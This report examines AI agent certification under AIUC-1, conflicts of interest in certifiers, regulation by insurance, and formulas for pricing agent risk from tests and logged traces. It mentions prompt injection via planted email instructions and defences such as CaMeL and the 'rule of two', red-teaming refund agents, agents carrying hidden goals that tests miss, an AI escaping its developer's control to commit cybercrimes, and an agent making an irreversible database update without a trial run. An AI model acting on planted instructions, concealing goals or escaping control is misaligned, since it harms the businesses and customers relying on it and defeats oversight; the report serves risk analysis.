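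Another difficulty is that ElevenLabs' customers give their agents different instructions and tools. A hotel's agent that only answers questions about breakfast can do little damage, while a bank's agent on the same platform might move money. Tests of the platform could show that its safeguards resist common attacks, but not that the bank had set sensible limits on transfers.

AIUC added controls for voice agents in the January 2026 revision of AIUC-1, only weeks before the announcement. It had a good reason to add them, because a voice agent can mishear a caller or respond to background speech. But AIUC was rewriting its standard at about the time it assessed a customer to whom the new controls would apply. A certifier needs customers' knowledge to write sensible requirements, but it has to avoid writing ones that a particular customer can easily meet.

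### AIUC's many roles

Certifiers usually earn their fees from the companies they assess. Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 do so too, which gives them some reason to please their clients. What sets AIUC-1 apart is how many of the roles one company holds:

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | The standards bodies ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC, with help from a consortium |
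| Approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | Authorities that license accountants | AIUC |
| Examines the evidence | A certification body | An accounting firm | An auditor that the vendor chooses |
| Attacks the agent | No outside test required | No outside test required | AIUC |
| Issues the result | The certification body | The accounting firm | AIUC |
| Arranges insurance | Not part of the scheme | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |

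National bodies in the US, the Netherlands and the UK have accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, but for AIUC-1 it depends on AIUC's approval. Zeltser concludes that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority. AIUC does consult a consortium that includes Salesforce, JP Morgan and Oracle, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author is also a member. Some of those companies sell AI agents, so they know the subject but also have a commercial interest in the advice they give.

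Zeltser also cites Zack Korman, who has argued that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. For example, AIUC helps vendors close gaps and then tests the result, so a poor score could reflect badly on AIUC's own advice. The usual rules forbid certifiers of management systems to consult for the companies they certify. Schellman follows that rule and advertises its independence, but AIUC does not separate the two roles in the same way.

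Zeltser compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, which earned fees from the companies whose debt they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC has made the same comparison more favourably. TBPN Digest reports that it modelled its standard on SOC 2 and the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money directly if certified agents caused losses. Rating agencies had no comparable stake in the debt they rated. This is reasonable in principle, but the argument's strength depends on how much AIUC would lose. Established insurers back its policies, so they may pay most or all of each claim. Firms that arrange insurance for others commonly earn a commission on each policy, and sometimes a contingent commission that depends on the insurer's profit.

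Suppose that AIUC earns both and that a single insurer pays all the claims. The insurer sells 20 policies through AIUC at $200,000 each, for $4 million in premiums. AIUC receives a 15 per cent commission, or $600,000. The insurer spends $400,000 on other expenses and pays $2 million in claims, which leaves a profit of $1 million. If AIUC's contingent commission is a fifth of the profit, it receives another $200,000. Now add one claim of $5 million:

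| | Without the large claim | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC's commissions | $800,000 | $600,000 | −$200,000 |
| Insurer's result | $800,000 profit | $4 million loss | −$4.8 million |

In this example, AIUC bears 4 per cent of the claim. Suppose it then considers another vendor with a one-in-ten chance of causing such a claim. The expected claim is $500,000, far more than the $200,000 premium, so the insurer should refuse the business. AIUC, however, would expect to lose $20,000 in contingent commission but earn $30,000 in ordinary commission, plus any fee for certification. If it thought only about that year, it would want to certify the vendor.

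AIUC presumably considers the longer-term consequences of a failure. An insurer that lost $4 million might stop working with AIUC, and AIUC would then lose its income from those policies. Many public failures among its certified agents would also seriously harm AIUC, a start-up with one main product. These pressures probably matter more to AIUC than its direct share of any one claim. They are weaker for small losses below the deductible and for failures nobody discovers.

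The financial argument also doesn't apply to a vendor that buys a certificate without a policy. Certification enables a vendor to buy AIUC's insurance, but the certificate alone doesn't entitle anyone to a payment. AIUC would still risk its reputation, as any other certifier does. *AIUC-1*, a glossary entry by the AI vendor Fini, is therefore misleading when it describes the standard as backed by insurance, so that an agent's conformance "carries a financial guarantee as well as a paper one".

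AIUC could answer part of the criticism by publishing how often certified agents fail and how many vendors it rejects. An independent laboratory could also repeat a sample of AIUC's tests. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should discipline auditors. By that reasoning, the insurers behind AIUC's policies should check AIUC's work, since they probably stand to lose more than AIUC.

### Wider recognition in 2026

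In 2026, older organisations began to recognise AIUC-1. On 30 June, the Cloud Security Alliance announced that companies with an AIUC-1 certificate could add a trustmark to their listings on its STAR register. That makes certified vendors easier to find, but the alliance does not repeat AIUC's tests. It is also a technical contributor to the standard, so its endorsement is not fully independent.

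The AICPA's support mattered more because the institute is responsible for SOC 2. On 19 October, it announced a joint offering with AIUC, which the two describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that the offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1.

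The two parts complement each other. In the refund example, AIUC's testers could check whether a customer can persuade the agent to exceed its $200 limit, and a SOC 2 auditor could examine whether the vendor controls who may raise that limit after the test. "Comprehensive" is still too strong a word if the vendor decides which agents to include. According to Umesh, the AICPA opened a public consultation on revising the SOC 2 criteria the same month, so they may change soon.

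Companies now also use the certificate to distinguish themselves from competitors. KPMG announced that its US firm was the first of the Big Four accounting firms with an AIUC-1 certified AI capability. On 18 November, BlackLine, which sells software to corporate finance departments, said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first in a narrow category is useful in advertising, but it gives buyers no information about how the agent performed.

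BlackLine had already obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in September 2025. The certificate covered the company's AI management system, although BlackLine (2025) called it a "trusted, verifiable foundation" for Verity, its set of AI tools. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both certificates. A finance department considering BlackLine now has outside evidence of how the company manages its AI and how at least one agent performed in tests. If the department wants an agent to match payments to invoices, it should ask BlackLine whether AIUC tested that agent, with which model and permissions, and how many attacks succeeded in the latest quarter.

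## 2025 to 2026: whether insurers can make AI companies more careful

An insurer that would have to pay for a refund agent's mistakes has a reason to get the agent fixed. "Regulation by insurance" is the idea that insurers can therefore do some of a regulator's work, such as inspecting companies and setting safety rules. CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the US, but finds that insurers currently regulate by withdrawing cover. It is less clear whether insurers that do sell cover make their clients more careful.

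### How insurance could reduce harm

Insurance creates moral hazard, so an insurer reduces harm overall only if its efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the result a "net regulatory effect".

An insurer could inspect the refund agent before selling the vendor a policy, and refuse coverage unless the payment software caps refunds. It could charge a lower premium if the vendor has better safeguards, and set a deductible. After a claim, it could check whether the vendor had kept the cap switched on.

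Insurers could also fund research. A vendor that discovers a defence against prompt injection bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the result. A post from the Institute for Law & AI points out that liability alone does not solve this problem. An insurer that covers many vendors has more reason to pay for the research, because a defence would reduce claims from all of them.

Suppose an insurer charges a vendor $200,000 a year and expects to pay $120,000 in claims. If it spends $10,000 helping the vendor fix a weakness and expected claims fall to $80,000, the insurer is $30,000 better off that year. At renewal, however, a rival could offer the safer vendor a lower premium without having paid for the repair. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses. Competition can also weaken standards directly, since a vendor that dislikes one insurer's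 inspection can go to another that asks fewer questions.

Somebody must also be able to make the company pay for the losses it causes. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. Standard contracts leave customers with most of the losses from agents, so a vendor's insurer has little reason to press the vendor to prevent mistaken refunds.

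The liability rules need to be clear as well. If a company is liable only when it was negligent, its insurer can save money by helping it win lawsuits or hide evidence, neither of which prevents an accident. Trout therefore thinks regulation by insurance works best with strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes even when it was not at fault. But Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance much more expensive.

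The insurer must be able to tell a careful company from a careless one. It can verify an agent's refund cap by reading the settings. But if no test could reveal a hidden goal, a vendor that had removed one from its agent would pay the same premium as a vendor that had not.

Finally, clients need enough money to fear a lawsuit. A start-up with $2 million cannot lose more than that, however much damage its agent does, so it has little reason to buy more than $2 million of cover.

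### What cyber insurers failed to learn

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that AI insurers can meet these conditions, because cyber insurers failed to. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which safeguards worked, then reward companies that adopted them. Insurers renewed their policies every year, so they could update their requirements faster than a government could write rules. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to strengthen companies' security.

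Insurers mostly relied on long questionnaires, in which they asked whether a company encrypted its data, updated its software regularly, had an incident response plan and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes to the last question and still have old accounts that needed only a password. Because insurers learned so little from the answers, most set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore often paid the same as before.

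Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* why insurers often didn't learn from their own claims which safeguards worked. Companies kept many incidents secret, and old data became a poor guide as attackers changed their methods. The lawyers whom insurers supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs might use it in court. An insurer could therefore pay a hundred claims without knowing how many of the victims had encrypted their data. Brokers and clients also pressed insurers to keep their checks light.

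Much of this applies to AI agents. A retailer whose agent overpays refunds may have no duty to report the error and good reason to keep it quiet. Schwarcz and Wolff say experts agree on little about how to make AI safer beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and red teaming. Testudo's promise to avoid invasive audits suggests that AI insurers already compete by keeping their checks light.

Many failures of AI agents are accidents, with no attacker adapting to each new safeguard as hackers do. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that this could make losses easier to predict, but they expect AI to change too quickly for it to help much outside narrow uses, such as those that performance guarantees cover. They are more hopeful about self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to measure.

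Their argument is strongest on prices. An insurer can also change behaviour by refusing to cover companies that lack a safeguard, without knowing exactly how much the safeguard reduces the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Tests like those in AIUC-1 reveal more than a questionnaire does, but they give vendors a financial reason to improve only if the insurer's price or terms depend on the results.

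Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require AI companies to report harms and conduct audits and tests. They point out that the US did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, a decade after the meeting in Washington. Reports of AI harms would also help insurers, so this proposal is compatible with regulation by insurance.

### Less activity instead of more care

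A driver can cause fewer accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Trout uses this distinction to answer Schwarcz and Wolff. He accepts that insurers will struggle to judge an individual AI company's technology, but argues that even a crude premium, which doesn't reward care, can make a company cut back on dangerous activities.

Suppose a vendor earns 15 cents, before insurance, on each payment its agents make. The insurer cannot judge how safe the agents are, so it charges every vendor 20 cents per payment. The vendor then loses 5 cents on each payment and must raise its prices or stop offering the service. Because vendors with much safer agents are charged the same, the premium gives the vendor no reason to spend money on halving its error rate.

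Trout's reply is right in this example because the insurer charges per payment. Cyber insurers mostly based premiums on a customer's revenue and industry. If AI insurers do the same, a retailer will pay as much to insure an agent that only answers questions as one that issues refunds, and will save nothing by cutting off the agent's access to money. Premiums will reduce dangerous activity only if they depend on something like the number of payments or the amount the agent can spend.

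Trout also limits his argument mainly to the developers of the most advanced models, and he expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. When a product harms the customers who bought it, they can switch to a competitor, so the market already rewards some care. Studies of pollution insurance fit this view. Cover for rare disasters such as oil spills appears to reduce them, whereas cover for small, frequent leaks, which are more like an enterprise agent's mistaken refunds, sometimes seems to make companies less careful.

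Trout does see a role for insurers in ordinary business AI. Companies find it hard to judge how reliable an AI system is, and an insurer can act as an independent check on its quality. He thought it was too early to tell whether the new AI policies were making vendors more careful.

Trout states that AIUC, his employer, did not fund the paper. He later led AIUC's July 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which is more ambitious than the paper about ordinary agents. Trout and colleagues want premiums to reflect tests of each system, so that vendors pay less for safer agents. That would answer the objection that crude premiums don't reward care, if underwriters can measure how much safer one agent is than another.

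### A developer that cannot pay for the harm it causes

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a harder case, in which the possible damage exceeds a company's assets and insurance, so the company has no financial reason to avoid causing even more.

Suppose a developer owns $1 billion, and each year its model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $10 million of expected damage but save the developer only $500,000, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

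The table shows how insurance changes the amount the developer saves by using the safeguard. It excludes the insurer's expenses and profit, and assumes the insurer pays before the developer does.

| Insurance limit | Annual premium without the safeguard | Developer's saving if the premium reflects the safeguard | Developer's saving if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
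| $2 billion | $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | Nothing |

The developer buys the safeguard only if the limit is $20 billion and the insurer rewards it. If the insurer ignores the safeguard, a fully insured developer has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

Trout's point about activity still holds, but only with very large cover. If the model earns $8 million a year before insurance, the developer would withdraw it rather than pay a $20 million premium, which is a good result because the expected damage exceeds the earnings. With a $2 billion limit, the premium would be $2 million and the developer would keep the model running.

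No developer in this position would voluntarily pay $20 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. Trout therefore proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also supports compulsory insurance, on the grounds that certifiers have an incentive to be lenient when developers choose and pay them.

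Trout suggests limits of about $2 billion or more. $2 billion is too little in the example, but he considers inability to pay a smaller problem than the race for market share and the neglect of safety research. He thinks companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could survive a $20 billion liability, but many start-ups could not.

The price of compulsory cover could also be far too high. After talking to insurers, Trout expected annual premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, even for cover of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, against expected claims of $2 million in the example. The developer would withdraw its model, and it would have to withdraw even a model ten times safer if the insurer could not tell the difference.

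### Electricity, nuclear power and cyberattacks

Supporters of regulation by insurance rely heavily on history. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safer buildings. All three were working with AIUC at the time.

The closest precedent for AIUC-1 is Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers helped found in 1894 to study the fire hazards of electrical equipment. It wrote standards and certified products. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers came to use its mark to decide whether to cover a product, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into law. This shows that insurers can get manufacturers to accept outside testing. Underwriters Laboratories' effect on fires is harder to isolate because building codes and firefighting also improved. Unlike a certified lamp, an AI agent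 can also change after the test, because its vendor can replace the underlying model.

Trout cites more direct evidence from road safety, a US study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but those who volunteered also became 30 per cent safer when monitored. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to give the insurer continuous access to the agent's logs.

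Nuclear insurers, like AI insurers today, have had very few accidents to learn from. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers who inspect power plants. It can add a surcharge to a plant's premium based on the plant's "Engineering Rating Factor". Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the industry's own safety index, which is usually private. The insurers therefore seem able to tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

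Nuclear insurers may also have judged the overall risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But insurers usually charge extra for risks they don't understand, so their high premiums may have reflected caution as much as knowledge.

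American Nuclear Insurers already covered plant operators in 1979, but good pricing did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year. Afterwards, the operators created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and an insurer that covers only the institute's members. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself, but it also depended on the government. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's licence. AI vendors in the US don't need a licence, so an insurers' inspector could not rely on the same threat.

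For cyber insurance, Trout relies mainly on the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40 to 60 per cent. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the industry's loss ratio was only 32.4 per cent. Insurers had charged enough to cover their claims, and by Trout's own standard, a ratio below 40 per cent suggests that they had charged too much.

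Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the Covid-19 pandemic, when employees began working from home and security suffered. Schwarcz and Wolff point to a surge in ransomware that insurers had not predicted, after which many clients' premiums doubled or tripled. They date the surge to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic can explain only part of it.

A loss ratio is poor evidence that insurance makes anyone safer. Suppose 100 companies each pay $50,000 in premiums and together claim $4 million, a loss ratio of 80 per cent. If the insurer doubles its premiums and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 40 per cent without any attacks being prevented. It would be better evidence if claims fell after insurers offered discounts for particular safeguards, but most cyber insurers based their prices on revenue and industry instead.

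### Losses beyond private insurance

Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial property and liability cover, spread over several policies. Trout and colleagues expect a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. Existing policies almost always exclude some of the main causes of larger disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack.

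AI developers could share such losses through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to check their safeguards. It could also lend the mutual its engineers. Trout hopes that compulsory insurance would push developers to form a mutual. If they refused, he would have lawmakers threaten to make insurance companies form a pool that charged developers more. But in a mutual with five members, a $20 billion loss would cost each member $4 billion, and a flaw in a technique they all used could cause losses for every member at once.

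Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the insurance industry, who receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. Alphabet has used such bonds for earthquake cover. An earthquake bond can use a measured magnitude as its trigger, but investigators might need years to establish whether an AI agent had caused a blackout.

A government backstop pays once losses exceed an agreed level. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. A federal programme that shares terrorism losses with insurers helped bring private cover back.

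Government backstops can themselves create moral hazard. Trout criticises the terrorism programme for charging essentially flat rates, and only after a loss. He also cites evidence that the programme made insurers less careful. Even without a backstop, companies may expect the government to rescue them for free, so he prefers one that charges according to risk. Cyber insurers have also asked for a backstop, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that it is still unclear which losses the government would count as catastrophic and what it would ask of insurers in return.

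No policy can compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay a claim or receive the money. A government could still charge developers in advance for the risk and spend the money on safety, as Trout suggests. The charge would work as a tax. If the government valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million, a one-in-100,000 annual chance of extinction would justify a charge of $80 billion a year. If the true chance were ten times higher or lower, the right charge would be $800 billion or $8 billion, and the government would have no past claims to help it determine which was correct.

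Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring against smaller disasters might help control extinction risks. An insurer that had to pay when an AI system escaped its developer's control and committed cybercrimes would want better containment, which might also prevent a worse disaster. But an AI system with a hidden goal might not cause any smaller losses first, so the insurer would have no claims to learn from.

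## 2026: pricing agents that have no loss history

Without past claims, an insurer has to estimate an agent's future losses some other way, and two groups proposed methods in 2026. Trout and colleagues, in the July report that AIUC led, would price each agent from tests and usage data. Xu and colleagues, computer scientists in Hong Kong and Hangzhou, would price each job from the log of what the agent did. Neither group names an insurer that uses its formula.

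### Why old claims mislead

Insurers usually sell a little cover for a new risk, collect claims data, and expand once they can predict the losses. Trout and colleagues expect this to work badly for agents because the technology changes faster than the claims arrive. They report that the length of task a coding agent can finish unaided doubles about every four months, or grows about eightfold during a one-year policy. Claims data can take a year or more to reach underwriters, and by then it may describe agents that nobody sells any more.

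Old claims data could lead an insurer to charge too much or too little. AIUC compared records of AI incidents with estimates of AI usage from 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents roughly doubled while usage grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 per cent over the two years. An insurer still using the 2023 rate in 2025 would have overestimated the frequency of incidents about fivefold. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and mix very different incidents.

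The largest losses seem to be growing. Air Canada paid C$812 for a mistake its chatbot made in 2022. In 2025, Google faced a lawsuit over false statements in its AI search results, which allegedly cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

Claims data also miss failures that nobody notices. A faulty agent may keep producing plausible wrong answers without crashing, and a retailer can't claim for mistaken refunds it hasn't found. Insurers do benefit when vendors rebuild much of their software every few months, because an undiscovered flaw then has less time to cause losses than a toxic chemical that injures people over decades.

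### A premium built from tests

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

| Term | What it measures | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The cost of an incident | Incident records, similar losses that did not involve AI, and red teaming |
| Probability | How often a task leads to an incident | Tests under ordinary working conditions |
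| Exposure | How much work the agent does | Usage data, such as the number of calls to the model |
| System factor | Features of the agent that raise or lower the risk | Its permissions, safeguards and human oversight |
| Sector factor | How dangerous mistakes are in that business | The customer's industry |
| Accumulation loading | The danger that many policyholders claim at once | Mostly judgement, since insurers have few models of it |

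Past loss data is most useful for estimating severity. A leak of customer records costs much the same whether an employee or an agent caused it. To estimate the worst case, the insurer would use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the agent fail. Testers might try to talk a refund agent into the largest payment it can make. To estimate the probability of a loss, they would instead give the agent typical requests and count the costly errors.

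Insurers often use a company's revenue or size as a rough measure of exposure. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure AI usage directly, as some motor insurers do with driving data from vehicles. Company size can mislead because a small retailer may let an agent handle all its refunds while a larger one lets it handle only a few. AIUC's partners report that usage tends to jump when a company moves an agent from a pilot to everyday work, so a premium set during the pilot would soon be too low.

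The report calls the formula schematic and gives no worked example. Suppose a retailer's refund agent handles 200,000 tasks a year and makes one costly error per 10,000 tasks, which costs $2,000 on average. Its safeguards give it a system factor of 0.8. The retailer sells electronics, which attract refund fraud, so its sector factor is 1.5. The accumulation loading is 1.25 and the insurer wants a profit margin of 20 per cent.

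Expected loss = 200,000 × 1/10,000 × $2,000 = $40,000

Adjusted for system and sector = $40,000 × 0.8 × 1.5 = $48,000

With accumulation loading = $48,000 × 1.25 = $60,000

Premium = $60,000 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = $75,000

Because the formula multiplies everything together, an error in any term changes the premium in proportion:

| Change to the example | Premium |
|---|---|
| None | $75,000 |
| One costly error per 5,000 tasks | $150,000 |
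| 600,000 tasks a year | $225,000 |
| No discount for safeguards | $93,750 |
| No accumulation loading | $60,000 |

The error rate is the hardest of these to check. By a statistical rule of thumb, an insurer would need about 30,000 trials without a costly error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Another limit of red teaming is that testers cannot infer from their own success how many criminals will try. Suppose they find that a determined attacker could get $1 million out of the agent. If the chance of that happening in a year is one in 50, it adds $20,000 to the expected loss, and the premium rises to $112,500. If the chance is one in ten, the premium is $262,500.

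The formula also omits the insurer's expenses, such as testing the agent every quarter and paying brokers and claims staff. If these expenses take another 20 per cent of the premium, the price in the example rises to $60,000 ÷ 0.60, or $100,000.

AIUC sells tests and arranges insurance, so a formula that relies on tests suits its business. The report's 37 authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and of the broker Aon. The report states that authorship does not imply endorsement by their employers, so these employees' authorship is not evidence that the companies price agents this way.

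### Discounts for safeguards

Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less for agents with better safeguards. They cite nuclear insurers, who have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent according to engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers, who offer discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security. They also want underwriters to distinguish between agent defences that sound alike. A creative attacker may get past software that tries to spot malicious instructions hidden in an email. A design called CaMeL gives firmer protection by separating the agent's instructions from the data it reads, so that text in the email cannot rewrite the agent's plan.

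They also suggest that underwriters ask whether a company's staff can explain the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have permission for at most two of three risky activities:

- process material from untrusted sources
- access private data
- communicate externally or make important internal changes

If the agent lacks one of the three, it is harder for an attacker who plants instructions in an email to steal or alter anything valuable. The report presents the rule as good practice without attaching a discount to it, though its general argument implies that an agent that follows the rule should cost less to insure.

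A refund agent can hardly avoid breaking the rule, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends them money. The retailer could comply by having an employee approve every refund, but this would probably cost more than it saved on insurance. At 30 seconds each, 200,000 approvals would take about 1,700 hours, or $50,000 of work at $30 an hour, while the safeguard discount in the example is worth $18,750. If employees checked only the largest 2 per cent of refunds, the cost would fall to about $1,000. The agent would still break the rule on small refunds, but the retailer could not lose much on any one of them.

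An insurer could count a safeguard twice. If the testers measured one error per 10,000 tasks with the safeguard switched on, that rate already reflects its benefit, and applying the 0.8 factor as well would make the premium $18,750 too low. To avoid this, the insurer would have to reserve the system factor for features that its tests did not capture, such as how quickly the retailer can switch the agent off.

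### A price for each logged job

Xu and colleagues work from the agent's log, or "trace", which lists the tools the agent used and the actions it took. They price each combination of customer, task and trace, which they call an episode, because the same action can cost one customer far more than another. They convert the trace into a dollar amount using fixed rules, which a customer or claims adjuster can check step by step more easily than a language model's judgement.

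The rules give each action a score:

Action score = irreversibility × (*w*₁ × reach + *w*₂ × uncertainty + *w*₃ × timing + *w*₄ × attribution)

Reach measures how much the action could affect, on a scale from 0 to 1. Uncertainty reflects how unsure the agent is about its choice. Timing depends on where in the job the action occurs, and attribution depends on how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent from the log. The weights *w* differ by field. Attribution gets half the weight in finance, and reach gets the most weight in coding.

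An action's irreversibility multiplies the other parts of its score. Reading a file scores zero, while a completed payment has an irreversibility of 0.90 and a permanent deletion has 1.00. The score for the whole trace is 60 per cent of the average action score plus 40 per cent of the average for the riskiest actions, so that a dangerous action still affects the score noticeably when most of the others are harmless.

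With *R* as the trace score, the next steps are:

Failure probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*))

Expected claim = failure probability × attribution × (1 − customer's share) × average insured loss

Premium = (1 + margin) × expected claim + *λ* × tail loss + administrative cost

The insured loss is what remains after the deductible, up to the policy's limit. The attribution term here is an average over the trace. It reduces the expected claim because the insurer may pay nothing for a loss, however large, that nobody can trace to the agent. The tail loss is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, and *λ* determines how much the insurer charges for it.

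In their worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then updates a company's live database. Only two of its ten actions change anything:

| Action | Irreversibility | Action score | Failure probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six searches and readings | 0 | 0 | 4.7% |
| Edit the program | 0.15 | 0.081 | 5.9% |
| Run tests | 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Update the live database | 0.90 | 0.621 | 22.6% |
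| Check the database | 0 | 0 | 22.1% |

The agent updated the database without a trial run. This action scores 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90), or 0.62. With $29,200 at stake and a final failure probability of 22.1 per cent, the expected loss is $6,453. Xu and colleagues put the tail loss at $18,327. The premium is $12,324, which is the expected loss plus a 5 per cent margin, 30 per cent of the tail loss (*λ* = 0.3) and $50 for administration.

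It makes little sense to pay $12,324 to insure one database repair if an engineer could check it first for $80, the cost that Xu and colleagues assume for a coding review. Even if the review prevented only 2 per cent of the expected loss, it would save about $130. They therefore use the score to control the agent as well as to price the insurance. The insurer or customer can stop the agent before an irreversible action if the expected saving exceeds the cost of a review. In the example, the score would trigger a warning just before the update. The premium must be based on completed traces from earlier jobs.

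The price is sensitive to small choices in the rules. The example uses the single riskiest action as the tail of the trace. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues average the riskiest fifth, which would be two of these ten actions. Averaging those two would reduce the failure probability for the same trace to about 13 per cent and the expected loss to about $3,800.

### Results on synthetic losses

Xu and colleagues first tested their method on a synthetic portfolio, with five runs of 5,000 episodes each. The average gap between an episode's price and its true expected loss was about $17,700 with one flat price and $569 with prices based on traces.

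Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. In a further simulation, the low-risk customers left and the flat price rose towards the cost of covering the riskiest ones. This is typical adverse selection, and it gives insurers a good reason to base prices on more than the name of the model.

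The $569 figure is much less informative about real agents. The simulation gave each episode a true failure probability, then generated the trace's risk features from that probability with some random noise, so the trace contained most of the information needed to estimate it. The method's scores ranked the simulated episodes with a correlation of 0.948, where 1 is perfect.

The score predicted failure only weakly on real traces. Xu and colleagues tested it on 5,000 logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' attempts to fix software, and obtained an AUC of 0.637. This means the score rates a randomly chosen failed attempt as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A neural network trained on the same logs reached 0.676, but an insurer would find it hard to explain the network's scores to a customer whose premium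 had risen.

A failed coding task also may not produce an insured loss, since an agent that fails to fix a bug and changes nothing may leave nothing to claim. In customer service, Xu and colleagues found signs that the relationship can reverse, because an agent that does very little may have failed when company policy prevented it from acting. An insurer would need to collect new data before applying the coding formula to refunds.

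They then tested how well the score could direct human reviews on 1,000 real coding traces. The loss in the table is the average for the worst 5 per cent of episodes. The figure without reviews is calculated from the reported 72 per cent reduction.

| Who decides when to review | Share of episodes reviewed | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0% | About $11,000 |
| A list of dangerous tools | 25.7% | $5,018 |
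| A panel of AI models | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| The trace-based rule | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The actions in these logs were real, but the losses were hypothetical. Xu and colleagues assigned each trace to a type of customer, estimated what a failure would cost, and assumed how much of that loss a review would prevent. Their rule selects episodes with large estimated savings, which gives it an advantage over the other methods because the experiment measures the estimated loss that remains. The result suggests that insurers can target reviews better than with a simple list of forbidden tools, but it doesn't establish that a retailer's worst losses would fall by 72 per cent.

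Experts checked the labels on 300 traces, and the second reviewer accepted 295 without changes. That reviewer saw the suggested answers, which makes agreement easier. Only 54 per cent of the explanations for a loss were marked as fully convincing, and the rest as partly convincing. The audit supports the rules' general logic but did not verify dollar amounts.

To check the dollar scale, Xu and colleagues collected 31 public losses, from Air Canada's payment to Moffatt to an estimated $2.3 billion from a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a US payments company. None was an insurance claim for an AI agent. Synthetic losses can help compare pricing rules under the same assumptions, but they cannot show how often agents cause claims, how courts will value the harm or whether customers will recover their data before anyone has to pay.

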